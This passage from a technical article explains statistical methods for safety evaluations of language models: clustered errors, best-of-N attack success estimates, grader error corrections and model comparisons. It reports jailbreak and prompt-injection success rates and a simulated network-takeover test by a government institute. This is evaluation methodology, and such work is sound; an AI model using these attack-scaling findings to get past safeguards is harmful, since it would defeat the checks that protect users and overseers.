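Evaluators rarely know $\rho$ in advance, and their groups differ in size. Miller recommends the *clustered standard error*, which estimates the effect of the correlation from the results themselves. Let $s_{i,c}$ be the score of prompt $i$ in group $c$ (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), $\bar s$ the average score and $n$ the number of prompts. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s).$$

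The extra term is a sum over pairs of prompts in the same group. A pair adds to the sum if both results fall on the same side of the average and subtracts from it if they fall on opposite sides. Suppose a test of 500 prompts, in 50 groups of ten, finds 50 violations. If the violations are scattered at random, the extra term is close to zero and the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If they fill five groups completely, the standard error is 4.2 points, the same as for five violations in 50 trials.

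Miller computed ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three capability tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, so the ordinary one understated the uncertainty threefold. The questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones would have. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions in ten languages each, the clustered error was 1.9 times as large as the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the two differed by only 10%. A safety test with each harmful request translated into ten languages has the same structure as MGSM, but the correlation between results on translations of the same request could be quite different.

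### How many sources a test needs

The clustered standard error needs a fair number of groups, because a few groups give little information about how groups differ, and a single group gives none. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the consequences on tests whose problems come from known sources.

In the GSM-Symbolic benchmark, each mathematics problem is a variant of a template. Qiu had a small open model answer the problems many times, then repeatedly drew test sets of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, which gives a design effect of 7.7, so the 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 independent problems. With the number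 of templates fixed, going from five variants per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The ordinary 95% interval covered the true score in 51% of the ten-template draws. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, raised coverage to 85%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 repositories, the same resampling method covered the true score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two repositories and never when they came from one.

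Qiu corrects for this by estimating $\rho$ from other data, either a pilot study or earlier results on the same benchmark, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated test sets. The correction failed for a different score, the share of mathematics problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts, where coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

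The same data can also guide the choice of sources before a test. Qiu used pilot data to predict that using ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured factor was 3.52. Both figures are medians over 20 ways of dividing the data, and single predictions were off by up to 16%. The textbook design effect gives only 2.77 because it ignores that the 100-template test used up much of the available pool, which makes its scores vary less from draw to draw. Qiu advises a pilot with at least 15 sources. On SWE-bench, public results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful as results from ten.

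Shared sources may not cause the extra variance, even when the design effect predicts it well. Qiu grouped the problems of a third test, MATH-500, by subject and difficulty and drew whole groups at random. The design effect predicted the spread fairly well, but the extra variance disappeared when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulties. For a safety test, this suggests fixing the share of each harm category first, then measuring how much paraphrases of one request agree within a category.

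None of Qiu's data come from safety tests, and the correlations can't be assumed to hold for such tests. The correlations ranged from 0.74 for mathematics templates to about 0.04 for coding repositories, and Qiu treats $\rho$ as a property of each model-benchmark pair.

### Several responses to one prompt

Repeated responses to one prompt also form a group. As described in the first section, the variance of a violation rate combines variation between prompts, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$, with variation among responses to the same prompt, $\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]$. Sampling $K$ responses per prompt reduces only the second component, to $\mathrm{E}[\sigma^2]/K$. Miller recommends stopping once this is much smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(x)$.

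The design effect expresses the same split in one number. For responses, $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, so $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each have an effective sample size of

$$\frac{nK}{1+(K-1)\rho},$$

which can never exceed $n/\rho$. In Miller's example, where the prompts' violation rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\rho$ is one third. Violation rates in safety tests usually cluster near zero. If they follow a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, their mean is 1%, most prompts almost never fail, a few fail often, and $\rho$ is one eleventh.

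| Responses to each of 500 prompts | Total requests | Effective sample size, rates spread evenly (ρ = 0.33) | Effective sample size, rates mostly near zero (ρ = 0.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 750 | 917 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 1,071 | 1,833 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 1,250 | 2,750 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 1,471 | 5,000 |
| No limit | No limit | 1,500 | 5,500 |

Extra responses therefore add more information in this rare-violation case than in Miller's example. Ten responses per prompt multiply the information by 5.5 instead of 2.5. Going from ten to 100 takes 45,000 more requests and less than doubles the information. Using 5,000 separately drawn prompts with one response each would give as much information as 100 responses per prompt. An evaluator who has both paraphrases and repeated responses can average the responses to each prompt and then compute the clustered standard error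 over groups of paraphrases.

Some evaluators set the temperature to zero so that each prompt gets nearly the same response every time. Miller advises against this unless the system will run at that temperature. In a true-or-false test where the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, temperature zero turns every chance above one half into 1 and every other chance into 0. This removes the variance within prompts but triples the variance between them. The average can also shift. If a system had a 1% chance of answering "yes" to each prompt, it would never answer "yes" at temperature zero.

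Reports need to state whether they count prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023. Anthropic collected five responses to each of 328 prompts, and in four cases the model produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Four prompts in 328 is 1.2%, with a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.33% to 3.09% if the prompts are independent. However, users receive responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640 collected. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, that number was between 4 and 20, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card does mention that one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses, which describes correlation within a prompt. In a preliminary review of nine such disclosures from AI companies, Kaur found one harm rate with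 an exact numerator and denominator, and no information about correlation.

### The violation rate at k attempts

An attacker who can try again cares less about the average response than about whether any attempt succeeds. The *violation rate at k attempts* is the share of prompts for which at least one of $k$ attempts produces a violation. An evaluator could make exactly $k$ attempts at each prompt and record whether any of them succeeded, but this wastes data. If the evaluator makes $n \ge k$ attempts at a prompt and finds $c$ violations, an unbiased estimate for that prompt is

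$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The estimated chance of at least one violation in $k$ attempts at a prompt is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts, chosen from the $n$ recorded, that contain a violation. With one violation in ten attempts, half of the possible sets of five include it, so the estimate for five attempts is 50%. Averaging these estimates over prompts gives the rate for the test. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this estimator to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on code generation. The more obvious formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, where $c$ is the number of violations, gives 41% in the same example and is too low on average.

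Some benchmarks report the probability that an agent passes all of $k$ runs, which is 1 minus the violation rate at $k$ attempts. Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) do this in *DUMA-Bench*, a security test for AI agents. They ran each combination of model and task five times and pooled everything into 1,960 runs per condition. The violation rate was 26.9% when the agent worked alone and 41.1% when it worked with a simulated user. They compared the rates with Fisher's exact test, which treats all the runs as independent. Even if the five runs of a combination always agreed, the difference would exceed four standard errors. But different models attempted the same tasks, and the benchmark has only 35, so for a claim about similar tasks in general, the effective sample size could be much closer to 35 than to 1,960.

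The violation rate at $k$ attempts depends on both the single-attempt rate and how violations are distributed over prompts. In all three cases below, the single-attempt rate averages 1% across prompts.

| Attempts | Every prompt has a 1% chance | Chances follow Beta(0.1, 9.9) | One prompt in 100 always fails, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% |
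| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 37% | 1% |

As reported in the first section, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance at each independent attempt, the rates would be 38% at ten attempts and over 99% at 100. The lower observed rates imply that some cases are much harder than others, or that later attempts are less likely to succeed than earlier ones.

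### Extrapolating to more attempts

The unbiased estimator works only up to the number of attempts actually made. Feng and colleagues propose a method called SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk) that predicts the rate at, say, 1,000 attempts from 100. It makes two assumptions:

1. Each prompt has a fixed chance of a violation, and attempts at that prompt are independent.
2. These chances follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

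The violation rate at $k$ attempts, $R(k)$, is then exactly

$$R(k)=1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $k$, the share of prompts that have not yet failed shrinks in proportion to $k^{-\alpha}$. SABER counts the violations in $n$ attempts at each prompt and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable. It then extends the curve from the last measured point:

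$$R(k)\approx 1-\bigl(1-R(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) case, 78% of prompts survive 100 attempts. Multiplying by $(100/1{,}000)^{0.1} = 0.79$ leaves 62%, so the predicted rate at 1,000 attempts is 38%, close to the exact 37%. The rate rises faster when $\alpha$ is larger. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one passage, but their formulas are right.

The tests of SABER covered 159 harmful requests, three attack methods, two models and two graders. When SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000, its average error over the 12 combinations of attack, model and grader was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious formula. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.) The obvious formula does worse because it assumes that a request with no violations in 100 attempts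 will never produce one. SABER's largest error was 6 points, and its prediction was too low in nine of the 12 combinations, which would make a model look safer than it is. The success rate at one attempt can also mislead. Against one model, an attack method that was less successful than another at one attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

This evidence comes from systems that failed often. The true rates at 1,000 attempts lay between 72% and 100%, and the extrapolation covered only a factor of ten. Feng and colleagues support the Beta assumption with a goodness-of-fit check, but the prediction for a well-defended system depends on a part of the distribution that such a check barely tests. After 100 attempts without a violation, a prompt that can never produce one looks the same as a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt, yet the second prompt has a 63% chance of producing a violation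 within 10,000 attempts.

A Beta distribution also implies that every prompt fails eventually, so $R(k)$ always rises towards 100%. That is wrong if a filter blocks some prompts every time. Suppose 80% of prompts never fail and the other 20% have a 5% chance of failing at each attempt. The average failure rate per attempt is again 1%, and the rate at 100 attempts is 20%, almost the same as for Beta(0.1, 9.9). The rate then stays at 20% however many more attempts the attacker makes. In this example the difference would be visible in the counts, because the vulnerable prompts would all have about five violations in 100 attempts, but real data are seldom so clear.

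In a rough check using the rates for Claude Opus 4.5, a Beta distribution that matches the figures for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% at 100 attempts, well above the reported 63%. This gap would be expected if some cases almost never fail. The check is inconclusive because it relies on three rounded figures, a small error in the first changes the prediction considerably, and the attempts may not have been independent.

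The confidence interval that Feng and colleagues give for the prediction accounts only for uncertainty in $\alpha$ and treats the measured $R(n)$ as exact. With 159 prompts and a measured rate of 70%, $R(n)$ has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points as an estimate for the wider population of similar prompts. The assumption that the chance of success stays fixed across attempts is also doubtful on a hosted endpoint, because the provider may change a filter or block the account partway through a long series.

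### Repeated grading and repeated runs

Each attempt in these formulas includes the grader's decision, which can be random. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had a language model grade each response ten times and counted a violation only if all ten verdicts judged it harmful. This lowered the violation rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, compared with a single verdict, in all 11 configurations they tested. When the grader's temperature was zero, the ten verdicts never differed and the rate did not fall, so the grader's randomness explained the whole drop.

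The drop under the unanimity rule isn't enough to support the conclusion by Monteuuis and colleagues that single verdicts inflate published rates, because the rule is very strict. A grader that recognises a truly harmful response 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row. Raising the grader's temperature from zero to one cut one attack's rate under this rule from 86% to 32%, although the attack had not changed. Ten verdicts on one response can show how consistent the grader is, but they count as only one trial of the system.

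Monteuuis and colleagues also repeated whole attack runs with five random seeds. For most configurations, the results differed by up to 20 points between seeds, and in one case by 50. The test set had only ten prompts, so one changed result moved the rate by ten points, and chance alone could produce much of that spread. They advise averaging over at least three seeds when the absolute rate matters.

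### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

Under Kaur's rule from the first section, an adaptive campaign, in which each probe depends on the replies so far, counts as one trial. Counting its probes as separate trials can give misleading results, because the estimator for $k$ attempts treats every set of $k$ probes as equally likely to have come first. If a campaign of 100 probes succeeds only at the hundredth, the estimator gives a 10% violation rate at ten attempts, because a tenth of all possible sets of ten include the successful probe. But the tester wrote that probe using what the first 99 had revealed, and could not have sent it among the first ten.

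The error is larger when no violations are found. Ten independent campaigns of 100 probes each, all without a violation, count as ten trials, so the upper limit on the probability that a campaign produces a violation is 26%. Counting the probes as 1,000 trials would instead give an upper limit of 0.3% on the violation rate. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse such formulas in their own favour.

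### The time to the first unsafe output

Counting a campaign as one success or failure discards the number of probes it needed. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict that number in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. For each prompt, they define $T$ as the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. If responses are independent and each has the same chance $p$ of being unsafe, then $T$ averages $1/p$ and gives the same information as $p$. $T$ is also well defined when each response depends on the earlier ones, as in an adaptive campaign, where no single $p$ exists.

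An evaluator who stops after 500 safe responses to a prompt knows only that $T$, the number of attempts needed to get an unsafe response, is greater than 500. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they call such observations *censored*. Davidov and colleagues adapt methods from medical research to compute a lower bound $L$ for each new prompt, such that $T \ge L$ for about 90% of prompts. If $L$ were 100 for every prompt, at most about 10% of prompts would fail within 99 attempts. $L$ can also vary by prompt, with riskier prompts getting lower bounds.

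To compute the bounds, the method first trains a model on prompts with many responses each, to predict how soon a given prompt might fail. These predictions can be badly wrong, so the method calibrates them on separate prompts. Checking a bound of 1,000 can take 1,000 responses, which is too expensive to do for every prompt. The method therefore picks prompts at random, collects enough responses to check their predicted bounds, and collects none for the others. A prompt with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times in the estimate. The method then adjusts the predictions until the estimated share of prompts that fail before their bound is at most 10%. It must set the number of responses for each prompt before collecting any of them, because stopping or continuing based on the results would invalidate the calibration.

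The guarantee holds even if the prediction model is poor and the responses to a prompt depend on one another. Its margin of error shrinks with more calibration prompts. In an experiment with 99,442 prompts from a toxicity dataset and a small Llama model, Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million responses. Their calibrated bounds came close to 90% coverage at every budget they tried, while the raw predictions were too conservative. An automatic toxicity classifier labeled the unsafe responses, so the coverage applies to its labels. Once calibrated, the method can produce a bound for a new prompt without generating any responses.

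The prompts must still be independent draws from one population, and ten paraphrases of the same request are not independent. The 90% is an average over that population, and Davidov and colleagues caution that it need not hold for a group of prompts chosen because their bounds are high. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who seeks out the one prompt in ten that fails before its bound.

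## Errors made by the grader

The calculations so far assume that the grader's verdicts are correct. But even if the grader makes few mistakes, most of the violations reported for a well-defended system can be false alarms, because nearly all of the system's responses are harmless and the grader could wrongly flag any of them.

### How grader errors change a low rate

Two numbers describe a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts. *Sensitivity* ($Se$) is the share of real violations that it flags, and *specificity* ($Sp$) is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If the true violation rate is $p$, the observed rate $r$ averages

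$$r = p \times Se + (1-p)\times(1-Sp).$$

Suppose 1% of responses are violations, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. Among 10,000 responses, it flags 90 of the 100 violations and 198 of the 9,900 harmless responses. The observed violation rate is therefore 2.9%, and 69% of the flagged responses are false alarms. If there were no violations, the observed rate would still be 2%.

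As with any bias, more trials only narrow the interval around the wrong number. With 100,000 responses, the 95% interval would run from 2.8% to 3.0%, far above the true rate of 1%.

Missed violations and false alarms partly offset each other. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that they cancel exactly when the true rate is $(1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$, which is 16.7% in this example. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below that point and too low when it is above, so the same grader makes a strong defence look worse than it is and a weak one look better.

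### Inverting the formula

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives $r = p(Se+Sp-1) + (1-Sp)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, it gives $(0.0288-0.02)/0.88 = 0.01$, the true rate of 1%.

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that people have also labelled, and those estimates have errors of their own. With $n$ graded responses, $m_1$ labelled violations and $m_0$ labelled harmless responses, the variance that Lee and colleagues use is

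$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}.$$

Suppose the evaluator has 10,000 graded responses and human labels for 200 violations and 200 harmless responses. Counting only the first term of the variance gives an interval from 0.6% to 1.4%. With all three terms, the interval runs from −1.2% to 3.2%. About 97% of the variance comes from estimating the specificity on only 200 harmless responses, because an error of one percentage point in the specificity moves the corrected rate by more than a point. Grading another 100,000 responses would hardly change the interval.

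The corrected rate itself can also be negative. The grader should flag about four of the 200 harmless responses, but it will flag six or more in about one labelled sample in five. The estimated false-alarm rate is then at least 3%, above the observed rate of 2.9%, so the corrected rate falls below zero. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at 0 and 1, so a lower limit of zero means only that false alarms could explain all the flagged responses.

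In simulations with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the interval by Lee and colleagues contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate they tried, while the interval around the raw rate almost never did. However, they tried only rates five percentage points apart, so they didn't test a rate such as 1%.

The uncertainty in the labelled sample also matters when an evaluator only wants to show that a failure rate is below some threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a significant loss of test performance when the grader's error rates are estimated rather than known exactly.

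### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* also combines many model labels with a few human ones, but it doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator has people label a random subset of the responses and measures how far the grader's rate differs from theirs. Let $\bar h$ be the violation rate that people find in the subset, $\bar g_{\text{sub}}$ the grader's rate in the same subset, and $\bar g_{\text{all}}$ its rate in the large set. The estimate is

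$$\bar h + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{all}} - \bar g_{\text{sub}}).$$

The original method sets $\lambda$ to 1. If people find four violations in 400 responses, and the grader flags twelve of them and 2.88% of the large set, the estimate is 1% + (2.88% − 3%), or 0.88%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance, so a poor grader has little influence on the estimate.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Their formulas give these standard errors for the running example, with 10,000 graded responses and 400 random human labels:

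| Method | Average estimate | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw rate | 2.9% | 0.17 |
| Human labels alone | 1% | 0.50 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1% | 0.83 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 1% | 0.73 |
| PPI++, best λ (about 0.3) | 1% | 0.43 |

Only PPI++ does better than using human labels alone, and the gain is equivalent to about 140 extra human labels. The figures are approximate because 400 random responses contain only about four violations. At this violation rate, the Rogan-Gladen correction would need a grader with a specificity of about 99.3% to do better than human labels alone, even with unlimited graded responses. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. Human labels alone had the lower variance in every case, although a grader did better on an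 easier benchmark.

The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled responses are not a random subset. To get 200 violations at a rate of 1%, people would have to read about 20,000 random responses, so an evaluator may collect violations from elsewhere. Suppose half of the labelled responses are violations, and the grader flags 46% of the labelled responses and 2.9% of those in the test. Prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = 1$ then estimates a rate of 50% + (2.9% − 46%), or 6.9%, instead of 1%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 1%, provided that the grader is as accurate on the collected responses as on those in the test.

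According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't influence which items the evaluator selects. An attacker who adapts each prompt to the previous reply breaks that assumption.

### How accurate graders are in practice

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested the graders in Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports a success rate for each. They ran 25 attack categories three times against each of three models, with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 responses. Most of Garak's graders follow fixed rules, such as searching for refusal phrases, so they can count an unusually worded refusal as a successful attack. The researchers also graded the responses with a language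 model, Grok-4.1. Its grades differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six.

For those 22 categories, another model, GPT-5.2, supplied reference labels. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched them.

| Attack category | Garak's own grader | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading (false claims) | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen (requests for malware) | 20.7% | 95.3% |
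| Topic (controversial subjects) | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Encoding (encoded text) | 71.7% | 73.7% |
| TAP (automatically refined attacks) | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay (recall of training text) | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Mean of all 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

Garak's own grader did better in four categories. Its 2% accuracy on the Misleading attack can't be random error, since flipping every verdict would raise it to 98%. The grader and the reference probably define success in opposite ways.

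The reference labels contain errors too. The first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. Of the 14 disagreements, four were false alarms on Encoding and three were missed violations on Topic. These are two of the categories where Grok-4.1 scores worst, so some of its apparent errors may be errors in the reference labels.

Erez and colleagues also put an interval around each attack success rate by adding and subtracting the share of verdicts that disagree with the reference. They call these confidence intervals, but the intervals ignore sampling error and have no stated coverage. They are better read as a limit on how far the success rate could move if GPT-5.2 replaced Grok-4.1 as the grader. If two graders disagree on 10% of responses, their rates can differ by at most ten points, and won't differ at all if false alarms and misses balance. The abstract gives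 a maximum of ±33%, but the 59.5% agreement on Topic implies about ±40 points. An evaluator can't use these accuracy figures in the Rogan-Gladen correction, because they combine sensitivity and specificity in one number.

An easy way to check a grader's specificity is to run it on responses to harmless prompts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave a jailbreak grader responses to ordinary harmless requests, and it flagged 61% to 70% of the responses as successful attacks. They therefore reported refusal rates instead of attack success rates. The grader's specificity could differ in a normal safety test, where many of the harmless responses are refusals, which may be easier to grade than helpful answers.

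### What the near-chance result covers

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. Schwinn and colleagues ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. An automatic grader called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged, judging only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses, but its counts are clear.) Schwinn and colleagues then tested four specialised safety graders on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Different passages of the paper put the graders' average accuracy between 53% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

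This result applies to responses that one grader had already misjudged or that were real violations, and leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of a typical test. Suppose a test produces 9,000 plain refusals and 1,000 responses that StrongREJECT flags, of which 216 are violations. A grader that passes every refusal and flags half of the rest at random is 95% accurate overall, yet it reports a violation rate of 5% when the true rate is 2.2%, and 78% of its flags are false alarms. A grader can therefore perform near chance on the difficult responses and still have the high accuracy that earlier validation studies found.

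People labelled only flagged responses, so the study doesn't measure how many violations StrongREJECT missed. Schwinn and colleagues also excluded hosted models, both as graders and as targets, because providers change them without notice and often suspended accounts that submitted harmful text for grading.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more damaging, because a single one is enough to count the whole prompt as a violation. In one comparison, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of flags that people confirmed. The attack with the highest reported rate, which relies on many attempts, had the lowest rate after this correction. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

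Adding graders is a less reliable remedy. In that study, the four graders agreed almost unanimously on some requests but were consistently wrong. In the Garak study, a majority vote of three language models matched the reference 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone.

### Graders that favour one model's style

Grader errors distort a comparison between two models more when they affect the models unequally, as they often do. In the study by Schwinn and colleagues, one grader was 45% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% accurate on those of a larger Gemma model.

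Suppose model A has a true violation rate of 1% and model B a rate of 0.5%. The grader's specificity is 98% for A but only 95% for B, because B explains its refusals at length and mentions the forbidden subject. With a sensitivity of 90% for both, the observed rates are 2.9% for A and 5.4% for B, so the safer model looks worse. Correcting both rates with A's specificity gives 1% and 3.9%, which widens the false gap from 2.5 points to 2.9.

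Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data, using biology exam questions instead of a safety test. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but raw verdicts from one grader, Mistral Large, placed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity widened this false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model avoided the confident reversal and placed the two almost level, but the interval was more than 100 points wide, too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels gave the right direction but overestimated Gemma 3's lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true value.

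The grader in that example could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and most safety graders should do better on typical responses. But the shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the grader was better and its accuracy did not differ significantly between the models. It produced a clear difference between two models that were nearly tied. Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and treating shared error rates as an assumption that needs justification. A safety comparison would therefore need human labels for responses from both systems.

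### When the grader itself changes

Many graders are hosted models, so a provider can change them between tests. If a grader's specificity falls from 98% to 97%, the observed violation rate of a system with a true rate of 1% rises from 2.9% to 3.9%, though the system has not changed.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed that scores from Perspective API, a hosted service that rates text for toxicity, had changed over time. When they rescored a 2020 dataset in February 2023, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored stored outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd. For one recently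 published method of reducing toxicity, a toxicity measure fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, and they found no announcement that would explain the drop.

Evaluators can correct for this by regrading all stored responses, old and new, with one fixed grader. The safest grader is a model whose weights the evaluator holds, run with the same instructions and settings for every response. A temperature of zero also helps, since Monteuuis and colleagues found that a grader sampled at higher temperatures can change its verdict on the same response. If only a hosted grader is good enough, the evaluator can regrade everything in one short period and record the date and model snapshot.

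An evaluator who switches graders has to estimate sensitivity and specificity again, because the old values no longer apply. Fiedler notes that this does not require new human labels, because the evaluator can run the new grader on responses that people have already labelled. Those labels still apply because they describe the responses, not the grader. Regrading every response with the same grader removes differences between grader versions, but that grader can still favour one model's style.

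Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model between full regradings, and to rescore every earlier model if the control scores change. With 300 control responses, a change in the grader that flips 1% of verdicts on similar text has a 95% chance of flipping at least one. A drop in specificity from 98% to 97% flips about 1% of verdicts and adds a full percentage point to every observed rate, so a smaller control set could easily miss a drop that large.

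## Comparing two models or two defences

Evaluators mostly use violation rates to compare systems, such as a new model with its predecessor, or a model with and without a filter. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap misses many real differences, but readers often take an overlap to mean that there is no real difference.

### The interval for a difference

Suppose model A produces 50 violations on 1,000 independent prompts, and model B produces 30 on another 1,000. The 95% intervals run from 3.6% to 6.4% for A and from 1.9% to 4.1% for B, so they overlap. But A's rate would have to be overestimated and B's underestimated at the same time for the true rates to be equal, and two large errors in opposite directions seldom coincide. For independent samples, Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

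$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2},$$

which is always smaller than the sum of the two standard errors. Here 0.69 and 0.54 percentage points combine to 0.88. The observed difference is 2 points, and its 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. Because this interval excludes zero, the difference is *statistically significant* at the 5% level. The *p-value*, the probability that two equally safe systems would differ by at least this much, is about 0.02.

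When the two standard errors are equal, the difference is significant at the 5% level once it reaches 2.77 times that standard error, but the separate 95% confidence intervals overlap until it reaches 3.92 times. Requiring the intervals not to overlap therefore amounts to testing at the 0.6% level instead of 5%. If intervals from independent samples don't overlap, the difference is significant.

With small samples, the normal formula is as unreliable for a difference as for a single rate, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. Newcombe's interval avoids this by using the Wilson limits of the two rates. With $l$ and $u$ for the lower and upper limits, it runs from

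$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)-\sqrt{(\hat p_A-l_A)^2+(u_B-\hat p_B)^2}\quad\text{to}\quad(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)+\sqrt{(u_A-\hat p_A)^2+(\hat p_B-l_B)^2}.$$

For two clean tests of 100 trials, it extends 3.7 points to either side of zero.

### An exact test for small counts

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model succeeded in 6 of 10, according to an AISI post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). These tests measure a capability rather than a defence, but the same statistics apply.

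*Fisher's exact test* calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If the checkpoints were equally able, the nine successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts. There are 167,960 ways to place them, and one checkpoint gets at least six in 62,120 of these, so the p-value is 0.37. Because the earlier checkpoint succeeded 3 times, the newer one would have needed 9 successes for a significant result; 8 gives a p-value of 0.07.

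A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equal. Newcombe's interval for the improvement runs from −12 to +60 points, which allows for anything from a slight decline to a very large gain. Comparing the steps completed in each attempt would use more of the data than counting finishes, since the earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The newer checkpoint also finished a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Those three successes prove without a significance test that it can finish that network, but they are weaker evidence of improvement, because the p-value would be 0.21 even if the earlier checkpoint had failed all ten attempts there.

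### How many prompts a comparison needs

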